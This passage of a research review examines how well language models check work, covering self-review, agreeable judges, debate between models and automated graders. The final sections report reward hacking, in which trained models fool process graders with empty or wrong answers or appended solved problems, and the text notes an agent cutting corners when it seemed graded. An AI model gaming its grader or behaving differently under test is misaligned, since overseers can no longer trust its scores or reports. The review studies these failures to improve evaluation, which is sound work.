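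The developer may also choose the wrong threshold. Suppose the bad patches in the collection get ratings of about 3 out of 10, so the developer blocks everything below 5. If the monitor gives its own bad patches a 6, they go through. A realistic test has to let the monitor produce the work it then rates.

Tests with fixed examples can still reveal the bias. In the 200 computer-use situations, some models rated actions as less risky when the actions were presented as their own, even though the models had not chosen them. The models in Tsui's tests had not written the wrong answers either, but they still had a large blind spot, probably because they had to check without being asked, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating every time.

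Moving the review to a new conversation is an easy remedy for the bias, but a weak reviewer will still miss many errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review them. It found 27% of the errors in a new conversation and 28% in the original one. A second review in the original conversation found 23% and did significantly worse than a review in a new conversation on a combined measure of missed errors and false findings. Every method produced at least two false findings for each true one, although Song's scoring program also counted real errors as false findings if they hadn't been planted.

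### Judges that accept too much

Models can also miss errors when they judge other models' work. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect programs by school students, then had all 14 judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. People had already labelled the feedback written by six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback, a pattern Jain and colleagues call agreeableness bias.

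Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepts everything agrees with people about 92.5% of the time. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback agrees with them slightly less often, about 91% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, but also 16.2% of the valid feedback. These rates are 37 percentage points apart, compared with about 21 for the judge in the example, so its verdicts depended more on whether the feedback was valid, even though Jain and colleagues describe it as struggling. Someone would still have to deal with the extra false alarms.

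Combining the judges helped only a little. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Under a minority veto, where four of the 14 votes were enough to reject, the panel rejected 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. About a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, compared with the roughly 2% that would have if each judge had independently missed 75% of it.

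Jain and colleagues then tried a statistical correction. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback, and it accepts 94% of a new model's feedback. If g is the share that is really valid, then

0.94 = 0.96g + 0.75(1 − g),

so g is (0.94 − 0.75)/(0.96 − 0.75), or about 90%. They solved equations of this kind for all judges and models together and used the human labels to fix the judges' rates. With labels for five models, the estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 percentage points. The largest error with the minority veto was 2.8 points.

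The correction improves the estimate of how often a model gives valid feedback, but it doesn't identify which feedback a student should ignore. It also assumes that a judge has the same detection and false-alarm rates for every model's feedback. It can't work for an empty check, because the formula divides by the difference between those two rates, which would be zero. Even in the example, an error of one point in the acceptance rate changes the estimate by almost five points.

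Newer models can still show high agreement but detect few errors. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna as checkers of a grammar benchmark. Each item has two sentences and a label marking which one is acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. In 19 pairs, no more than half of them chose the sentence labelled acceptable, so a checker should flag those labels as doubtful.

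When the models had to pick the better sentence, they agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more often than panels of five people did. But they flagged only 9% to 20% of the doubtful labels, whereas a single person flagged 47%. Accepting every label would also have given an agreement rate of roughly 95%. Judging by Tang and Qu's precision figures, the models wrongly flagged between about 1% and 4% of the good labels, so their checks were weak but still provided some information. The single person wrongly flagged about 14%.

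The English figures are imprecise because they are based on only 19 doubtful labels. In a larger set of Quebec French sentences with 112 doubtful labels, the models flagged 38% to 46% of them and a single person flagged 50%. When asked to rate each sentence separately, the models caught more doubtful labels in both languages but also flagged many more good ones.

The models did not see the label when they picked a sentence, so they can't have been deferring to it. They also seem to share preferences with other models. Ten open language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on good pairs that a Gemini checker had flagged than on good pairs it had accepted. Deleting everything it flagged raised the ten models' scores by 5.6 points, while random deletion had no effect. A benchmark that AI models have checked may therefore leave out some of the items that models get wrong and people get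 right.

### How planted errors differ from real ones

A planted error can be easier to find than a real one, even if the text is the same. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on multiplication and Sudoku problems with planted errors, teaching them to write "Ah! I made a mistake" and correct the error. In Sudoku, one model recognised 94% of new planted errors but only 8% of the errors made by a version of it without this training. In multiplication, another model recognised 83% of new planted errors but only 20% of those made by its version without the training.

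The planted multiplication errors were fairly realistic. In a check on 100 real errors per model, the program that generated the planted errors reproduced at least 95% of the real ones exactly when given 10,000 tries at each. The difference in recognition probably comes from the context. A program can put a wrong digit where the model would have calculated correctly, so the digit looks out of place. When a model makes the mistake itself, redoing the calculation may give the same wrong digit. In one case, a model still recognized 78% of real errors but corrected only 40% of them, often repeating the original mistake. These were very small models trained on planted errors, so the gap may be smaller for other checkers.

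Edits can also leave clues that let a checker spot the faulty version without understanding what went wrong. In many of Sanayei and colleagues' pairs, the control is the unedited recording, so a checker could react to an odd gap in the faulty version's log. For the false claims, Sanayei and colleagues added a sentence to both versions, which removes most of these clues.

The checker may also notice that it is being tested. One fault that Sanayei and colleagues planted, taken from an existing list of agent failures, is an agent writing that it cut corners because the session seemed to be graded. If a checker also changes its behaviour when it suspects a test, its measured rates will not hold in ordinary use. The self-rating experiments give some grounds for concern, because models treated other models' patches differently from their own even when the conversation presented both as their own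 work.

Real errors that an independent test can confirm, such as those in the patches Khullar and colleagues used, don't carry the clues that editing leaves. But a patch that really failed has no correct version that differs only in the fault.

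## Controlled experiments on debate between models

In a debate, a model reviewing work sees other models' arguments, which may reveal an error it would have missed alone or lead it to drop a correct objection. "Debate" can mean either peer discussion or judged debate. In peer discussion, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and try to agree, often with a vote at the end. In judged debate, a separate judge decides. Neither arrangement checks the work if the peers simply follow one another or the judge considers only who spoke and how.

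### Persuasion, yielding and second thoughts

An agent that switches to a peer's answer may have been convinced by the peer's argument, may have gone along with the group, or may have been about to change its answer anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, first answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, without seeing one another's answers. They disagreed on about a fifth of the questions. For 1,040 of those, Hao and colleagues returned to each agent's first answer and asked the agent again in three separate runs. In one run the agent reconsidered alone, in another it saw only which options the others had chosen, and in the last it also saw their reasoning.

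An agent that changes its answer when alone does not need peers to explain the change. If it keeps its answer alone but switches to a peer's option after seeing only the options, it has yielded, because it has read no argument. An agent that holds firm in both of these runs and switches only after reading the reasoning may have been persuaded. With five agents on each question, there were 5,200 cases:

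| When the agent changed | Cases | Share | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37% | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Not alone, but after seeing positions | 960 | 18% | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only after seeing full reasoning | 487 | 9% | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Other patterns | 143 | 3% | – | – | – |
| Never | 1,687 | 32% | – | – | – |

Of the agents that changed their answer in at least one run, 55% had changed it when alone, and just 14% switched to a peer's answer only after reading the arguments. Someone who saw only the full debate would probably have attributed far more of the changes to the discussion.

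The split is less exact than the table suggests, because a model can answer the same question differently from one call to the next. On GPQA-Diamond, identical first calls gave different answers in 22% of comparisons. The peers were also copies of the same model, so their answers were probably ones the agent might have given anyway, and an agent that changed at random would often have seemed to adopt a peer's answer. The wording of the request also affects how often answers change. On GPQA-Diamond, a neutral request to answer again changed 9% of answers, while a request to reconsider changed 17%. The rate varies even more between models. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when alone and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

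### Whether arguments make agents more discerning

Switching helps if agents adopt right answers more readily than wrong ones. Hao and colleagues compared agents that started right with agents that started wrong but had at least one peer with the right answer, and adjusted for how many peers supported each agent's first answer. When agents saw only their peers' positions, those that started wrong switched to the right answer 33% of the time, while those that started right switched to a wrong answer 24% of the time. Their concessions therefore depended to some extent on who was right.

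With full reasoning, the two rates were 40% and 32%. The arguments made agents more likely to switch, but by about the same amount in both directions, so they became no better at telling good answers from bad ones. Among the 487 cases that best fit persuasion, slightly more agents abandoned a right answer than adopted one.

Reading each other's arguments made the agents' final vote no more accurate than reconsidering alone. On the disputed questions, the average agent was right 42.2% of the time after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading the others' full reasoning. But the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both cases, up from 76.2% before any reconsideration. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the full reasoning corrected 107 majority answers, spoiled 107 others and used 57% more tokens.

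In a separate test, Hao and colleagues had one peer defend a wrong answer in four different ways. They used 500 cases in which GPT-4o had seemed especially easy to mislead, so the percentages are much higher than in an ordinary debate.

| What the peer supplied | GPT-4o adopts it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopts it | Qwen3-Plus adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
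| The answer and general text that solves nothing | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| The answer and a plausible wrong argument | 87% | 37% | 54% |

GPT-4o was more likely to adopt an answer when it came with general text that merely resembled reasoning, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less likely to, so the two models differ in how well they check what they read. But plausible wrong arguments about the question itself misled all three models more often than the general text did. These arguments were also about 100 tokens longer, so their content may not explain the whole difference.

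Telling agents to think for themselves did not measurably improve accuracy when Hao and colleagues tried it on the 20% of agents most likely to switch answers. Those agents adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

### Majorities and sycophancy

An agent in a group also has to decide how much weight to give the number of peers on each side. Wu, Li and Li studied this in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), using logic puzzles in which each player is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies, or a spy who may do either. Teams of three or four agents discussed one player at a time, and each agent could then revise its view of that player's role.

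Agents that started in a correct majority ended with the correct answer more than 97% of the time. For agents that started in an incorrect majority, the rate was 34% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30% for GPT-5 mini, and only 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one team. Wu and colleagues attribute these low rates to pressure from the majority. But these agents had chosen the wrong answer themselves, so they may also have kept it because it was their own or because they couldn't solve the puzzle. The dissenting agent may have been wrong too.

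Models also have a general tendency to agree with others at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, looked for it in debates between Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, and Llama 3.3-70B. They took debates in which the agents disagreed at the start and at least one was right, and counted how many failed to end with everyone agreeing on the right answer. Between two copies of Llama answering common-sense questions, 86% failed. (This includes debates that ended in continued disagreement, so it is not a rate of surrender.)

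Yao and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini score each agent's sycophancy from 0 to 100. Across settings, the scores correlated strongly with how often agents abandoned right answers (r = 0.90). But the scoring instructions define sycophancy partly as changing one's response to match others without independent reasoning, so the two measures overlap. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about why agents abandon right answers.

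A more direct test was to instruct agents to be more or less agreeable, on an eight-level scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Teams of two peacemakers tended to do worst, and many of the best teams combined an agreeable agent with a more independent one. But the effects were small. When two copies of Qwen debated, accuracy on the common-sense questions stayed between 82.0% and 83.9% for every combination, and the largest difference in any setting was 5.9 points. Sycophancy may be a problem in these debates, but changing how agreeable the agents were told to be did little to fix it.

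### Saying "I agree" and changing an answer

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) recorded how much agents said they agreed separately from the answers they held. Newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6 as well as Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, debated 50 opinion questions from international surveys in groups of two or three. For each reply, an agent received friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. It then reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering and which survey option it now preferred.

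Under friendly instructions, agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile instructions. An outside model that read the replies without seeing these reports gave the same rating in 82% to 92% of cases, so the tone had also changed what the agents wrote. But in the two-member debates, agents changed their preferred option from one of their turns to the next only 4.1% to 5.2% of the time. By the end of a debate, over 90% of answers were the same as at the start.

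In one exchange, two agents rejected the claim that a university education matters more for boys than for girls. Under hostile instructions, one reported strong agreement with the other's message but challenged two of its reasons. The other accepted both corrections, rewrote its explanation and kept its answer. The discussion was sensible, but counting the replies that agreed or disagreed would have shown little about what it changed.

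The low rate of switching doesn't show that the agents were stubborn, because the questions have no right answers and agents that choose the same option at the start, as these two did, have nothing to concede. The reports of agreement were still informative. After a peer mildly disagreed with it, an agent that strongly agreed with the peer's reply switched options in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the group, while an agent that mildly disagreed in return switched in at most 3%. But Qian's results rule out using the general tone of a debate to judge how much checking took place.

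### Giving in without losing the premise

An agent can also do the opposite and change its answer while still representing the facts behind the old one. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested four open models on questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to work out that the country is Spain. After the agent had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer and the agent answered again, without anyone mentioning the intermediate fact.

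Ni and Zou then looked for that fact in the activations of agents that had given in. Their method estimates which words a model is inclined to produce later, even if it never writes them. They counted how often the original fact was among the 100 highest-ranked words and subtracted the same count for an unrelated control.

| Model | Gave in, own first answer visible | Fact above control | Gave in, own first answer hidden | Fact above control |
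|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 85 points | 89% | 43 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 22 points | 73% | 29 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 24 points | 36% | 37 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 3 points | 71% | 25 points |

In three of the models, agents that stated the majority's answer often still represented the fact that pointed to their own answer. Llama did so clearly only when it could not see its first answer. Hiding that answer also changed how often agents gave in to the majority, most of all in Qwen3.5-4B, where the rate rose from 8% to 89%. A debate's outcome can therefore depend heavily on a design detail unrelated to the arguments.

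A model may represent a fact without believing it, because it may have worked the fact out again from the question, as the runs with a hidden answer suggest. Ni and Zou also strengthened the fact's representation in agents that had given in, to see whether they would return to their original answer. At the best setting, they did so in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when the strengthened fact was unrelated. Strengthening the representation had essentially no effect in Gemma or Llama. The experiment used only facts that the models knew well, which made up between 3% and 9% of the collection.

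When copies of each model debated freely, a first-round count of these hidden votes, based on activations, was less accurate in all four models than a count of what the agents said. Activations may help to show that a consensus is shallow, but they don't reliably show which agents are right.

### Peer debate against working alone

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate with two controls. Teams of ten copies of a small model (7 or 8 billion parameters) answered difficult mathematics and science questions in three rounds, followed by a vote. Between rounds, the copies in the debate condition read their peers' reasoning, while those in the controls either revised their answers alone or read reasoning about unrelated problems.

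| Model and questions | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science and logic | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, science and logic | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science and logic | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

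Debate never beat revising alone, although it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The differences for Llama were too small to be reliable. Agents adopted the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, which is not a problem when that answer is right. In mathematics, Qwen agents corrected 19% of their wrong answers after reading their peers' messages and changed only 7% of their right ones to wrong ones, but their vote was still less accurate than that of agents revising alone. One possible reason is that reading the same messages makes the agents' errors less independent, as in the urn model.

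This was a hard test for debate because the models were small, the ten agents were identical, and each saw only a version of its peers' reasoning shortened to at most 140 tokens. The martingale theorem predicts little benefit for such a team, but not losses as large as Ministral's. Except for Qwen in mathematics, each result also comes from only 100 questions.

The logic puzzles give the most favourable evidence for peer debate. Wu and colleagues report that the groups' accuracy rose from 17% to 69% on four-player puzzles and from 3% to 36% on eight-player puzzles. A stronger model broke the groups' ties, but that does not explain why individual agents also improved, from 35% to 77% on the four-player puzzles. Agents whose behaviour fitted the better arguments, as rated by another model, ended up right more than 90% of the time. These puzzles may suit debate unusually well because assigning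 a player the wrong role often leads to a contradiction that a peer can point out. But Wu and colleagues did not test agents that went through the players again without debating, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning.

Yao and colleagues also found that three agents, two copies of Qwen and one of Llama, reached 73.0% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 66.5% for the better model alone. A simple vote among the three agents' first answers might have achieved part of this gain. The current evidence for peer debate is strongest for agents that differ and can check one another's reasoning, and weakest for copies of one model answering multiple-choice questions.

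### Five tests with a weaker judge

Judged debate worked well in some earlier experiments where the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests the harder case where the judge can see everything, so the critic has to help by examining the answer rather than by revealing information.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with solutions a program can grade. The proposer and the critic ran on the same strong model, and each made two speeches before a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the baseline, known as consultancy, the proposer argued for its own solution with no critic.

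The study scores judges by macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for "right" verdicts and one for "wrong" verdicts. The F1 score for "right" verdicts combines the share of those verdicts that are correct with the share of right solutions that the judge recognises, and the score for "wrong" verdicts is calculated the same way. A judge that always gives the same verdict therefore scores poorly, even if most solutions are right.

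| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checks in consultancy | Judge checks in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

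Debate helped clearly in the first three pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two. Where it helped, judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, while their false-alarm rate hardly changed. In consultancy, hearing only the proposer made judges more likely to accept both right and wrong solutions. With simpler instructions for the judge, the first pairing gained 7.3 points from debate instead of 14.0.

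The study explains the split by whether the critic offers a usable advantage, meaning that the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge at this, and in the small Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. Being better at checking solutions than at writing them was not enough, because that was true of models in all five pairings.

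The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked through the problem itself, based on a review of transcripts in which it had reached the right verdict. In the two pairings without a gain, it did this far less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. Adding a second reviewer can therefore weaken the first reviewer's own checking, even if the transcript contains more criticism.

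In the two pairings where the judge stopped checking, the critic also had no real advantage, so the experiment cannot show which of these kept the judge's score flat. A judge that simply repeated a critic as accurate as itself would score the same as it did alone. In the three pairings that gained, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of the critic itself, as they would have if they had copied it. The transcripts are good evidence that these judges did check, but their scores do not show that checking improved on the critic's verdict. Showing that would require critics that sometimes deliberately attack right solutions or defend wrong ones. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule, and the three that gained had the most capable models.

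### Which part of the debate checks anything

The study also removed the rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the opening statements. In the pairings where debate helped, this made no measurable difference to the scores, and the verdicts were the same in 94% to 99% of cases. The critic's agreement or disagreement with the solution was already set before the opening statements. The useful checking was therefore the critic's first examination of the solution and then the judge's check of the objection, with no detectable contribution from the back-and-forth that makes the procedure look like a debate.

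At least for code, extra text or computation does not explain the benefit either. Judges did worse when two consultants argued independently for their solutions than when they had a critic. For someone who only needs a verdict, the sensible procedure that takes the least work is one answer, one independent critique and one judge who tests the critique.

Rebuttals might matter more with a worse or less honest critic. The critics in this experiment mostly erred by accepting wrong solutions and seldom invented faults in right ones, so the proposer had few false objections to rebut. The experiment did not address whether rebuttals help when models learn from debates.

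### Human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) compares human and AI judges who first state an opinion and then read a debate. Its 100 pairs of true and false statements concern little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement in three short turns. About half of the 507 human participants held a mistaken general belief about the topic beforehand.

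Human judges who read a debate alone improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. These results are useful because people with no expertise changed more of their opinions from wrong to right than from right to wrong, even though one debater always argued for a falsehood.

The evidence for this improvement is weaker than it might seem from the total of 507 participants, because they were divided among five conditions. Based on the percentages, only about 92 people judged a debate alone. Their initial score was below the 50% expected from guessing, and with so few people, their final score of 57.6% is statistically compatible with guessing. Another group read a debate before discussing it with others, and improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. That difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests,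 but it does make it more likely that debate helped.

The AI judges had mixed results when they judged without any instruction about what to believe:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

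Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant, so the paper's title is easy to misread. Most of these models were far more accurate than the human judges, both before and after the debate. They already got many answers right, which left fewer errors for the debate to correct and more right answers that a skilled defence of the false statement could overturn. Several of the models are also well behind current ones, and Gemma is very small.

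The researchers instructed half of the AI judges to hold a mistaken general belief so that the judges would have more to correct. Debate then raised overall accuracy from 50% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 54% to 61% for GPT-4o, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers told judges to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so a judge that kept its assigned view may have been playing its role.

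Factors unrelated to the merits of the arguments can also influence a verdict. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral and other subjective questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and weaker model, as the judge. When debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. When debaters could pick a side after reading a description of the judge, they tended to pick the one that suited it, even if they had earlier preferred the other. They were more persuasive when defending their own earlier opinion, which supports the hope that sincere arguments have an advantage. But another model that compared the arguments directly rated the insincere ones as better. Carro and colleagues could not measure accuracy because the questions had no agreed answers.

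Judges who discuss a case can yield to one another as peers do, although they might also correct one another's weaknesses. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority changed its answer in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority judge changed its answer in 54% of cases, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven that mixed models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Among people, discussion after the debate barely changed accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). A vote weighted by each person's confidence, without discussion, was right 65.3% of the time.

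## Altering inputs to automated graders and training against them

A debate judge gives one verdict on one answer, but an automated grader used in reinforcement learning may score tens of thousands. A flaw that affects very few ordinary answers can therefore end up shaping most of what the model being trained writes. Researchers look for such flaws by altering the text the grader reads or by training a model against the grader.

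Many of these tests use process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Tiwari and colleagues use the last step's score as the reward when the grader is one of Skywork's open models, which estimate at each step the probability that the solution will end up right. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first wrong step, they use the lowest step score.

Either kind of grader might learn what good reasoning looks like instead of how to check it. It learns from examples labelled right or wrong, and this training doesn't force it to redo the mathematics. If the right solutions in its training data also tend to be complete, tidy and confident, it can predict many of the labels from those features. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression of many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument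 can get the same score. Relying on these features may work well for ordinary solutions, because tidy ones are probably right more often, but it stops working once a model learns to write tidy solutions that are wrong.

### Removing the question

A grader that checks whether a solution answers a question should need to see the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question and found that the scores hardly changed. The scores changed more when they removed half of the solution steps, paired the solution with a different question, or changed the numbers in the question.

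Another test measured whether the graders could still pick good answers. A model wrote 8 or 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, and the grader chose the one with the highest score. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of problems.

| Grader | Single answer, no grader | Question shown | Question removed | Wrong question shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
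| Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama process grader, best of 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |
| Llama outcome grader, best of 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |

The smaller Skywork grader improved accuracy by 2.1 points when given the question and by 1.7 points without it. The Llama graders lost more of their benefit without the question, but kept over two thirds of it.

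The graders can still be useful without seeing the question, because a solution usually restates the facts it uses and an arithmetic error is visible in the solution itself. All the candidates also addressed the same question, so the graders rarely had to reject a solution to some other problem. When given the wrong question, the Llama graders chose no better than a single answer, so they evidently do compare the solution with the question when they have one. The weakness is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The Skywork graders probably catch few solutions that misread the question, since seeing it added so little to their choices.

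### Rewording solutions and adding errors

Tiwari and colleagues made a wider range of changes. They had GPT-4o alter thousands of solutions and checked that each alteration did what they intended. Rewording a solution should leave its score unchanged, and adding errors should lower it. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average change.

| Alteration | Qwen 7B grader | Skywork 7B grader |
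|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Solution paired with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both graders passed the rewording tests, but they were uneven at catching errors. The paper is inconsistent about which grader did better on mismatched questions. Its text describes a typical drop of 0.8 for Skywork and almost none for Qwen, but its averages show a larger drop for Qwen.

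The graders' different purposes may explain some of the gap on false assumptions. In one example, the altered solution assumes for no reason that two numbers are both greater than 20. If the rest of the solution never uses this assumption, the answer may still be right, so a grader that predicts success need not lower its score much, but one that looks for the first wrong step should flag the assumption. The Qwen grader's score fell by 0.85 when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, so Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that such graders detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning is too strong for that grader.

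### Training a model against the grader

The same paper then trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on problems from the 2024 AIME, with the grader's score as the only reward. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

With the 1.5B Skywork grader, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. The model had learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. With the Qwen grader, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with a single sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

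The Qwen grader correctly found no mathematical error in this sentence. The reward formula was at fault, because the lowest score in a one-sentence answer is the score of that sentence, and nothing required the model to solve the problem. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports a similar failure, in which a model learned to reply "Thank you." or nothing. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model failed the problem it was given, appended a different problem with its solution, and got full marks. A rule about the format of the answer can block cases like these, but elaborate wrong reasoning is much harder to exclude this way.

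### How much of the gain was style

Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions to find out what the Skywork grader was rewarding. On problems from the 2025 AIME, which were not in the training set, the untrained model's solutions received an average reward of 0.246 and the trained model's received 0.641. When the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472.

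Training had therefore raised the reward by 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395. Rewording removed 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169 of this, or 43%, which they attribute to style. They attribute the remaining 0.226, or 57%, to content. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so this doesn't mean the content was better in any useful sense. The content share may include the effect of wrong arguments that resemble right ones in structure.

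The 43% is also less certain than it looks, because it assumes that rewording would not have lowered the scores of the untrained model's solutions. If rewording lowered every solution's score by 0.05, for example, training would account for only 0.119 of the drop, and the share due to style would fall to 30%.

Rewording hardly affected the scores of ordinary solutions, which nobody had optimised, but it removed much of the trained model's gain. Training tries many phrasings and keeps those that score well, so it can find a rare phrasing that the grader overrates, even if most changes of wording make no difference. The two experiments also used different graders, the 7B Skywork model for the ordinary solutions and the 1.5B model for the training reward, and the smaller one may be more sensitive to style.

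### Was the grader to blame?

A 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2024 can solve almost no AIME problems, so exploiting the grader may have been its only way to raise its reward. Even a perfect reward signal might not have improved its accuracy.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared rewarding models for a judge's approval with rewarding them for correct answers. Two small Qwen models practised school mathematics, and the judge was a language model that saw each solution and gave a one-word verdict on whether its final answer was correct. In 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points, although the judges accepted more and more answers in every pairing where Wang recorded this. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the 1.5B model gained 5.4 points, so the judge was responsible for its lack of progress in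 the judged runs. The 0.5B model gained only 2.2 points, which is within the range of chance, so the judge may not have been its main obstacle.

Hard problems also make exploitation more likely. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a model against the same judges on easy and hard problems. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the model exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and it never did so on the easy ones. Training strongly reinforces a worthless answer that fools the judge when most answers in its group are wrong, because it then scores well above the average. If most are right, it scores no better than the others. The AIME experiment was therefore close to a worst case.

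Training on a grader's scores can also work. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, 2026) built a grader without human labels by training a language model on its own estimates of where each solution first goes wrong. With this grader as the reward, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B became 4% more accurate than with a reward for correct final answers. A grader trained on human labels for the same solutions was much easier to exploit. Gadetsky and colleagues still saw some exploitation of their grader, but it was rarer and less severe.

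### Changing how the scores count

The rule for combining step scores affects which tricks will raise a solution's overall score. Suppose a solution has steps that score 0.95, 0.40 and 0.97, for an average of 0.77. If the model adds seven trivial steps that score 0.98 each, the average rises to 0.92 even though the bad step is still there. If the rule takes the lowest step score instead, the overall score is 0.40 with or without the added steps.

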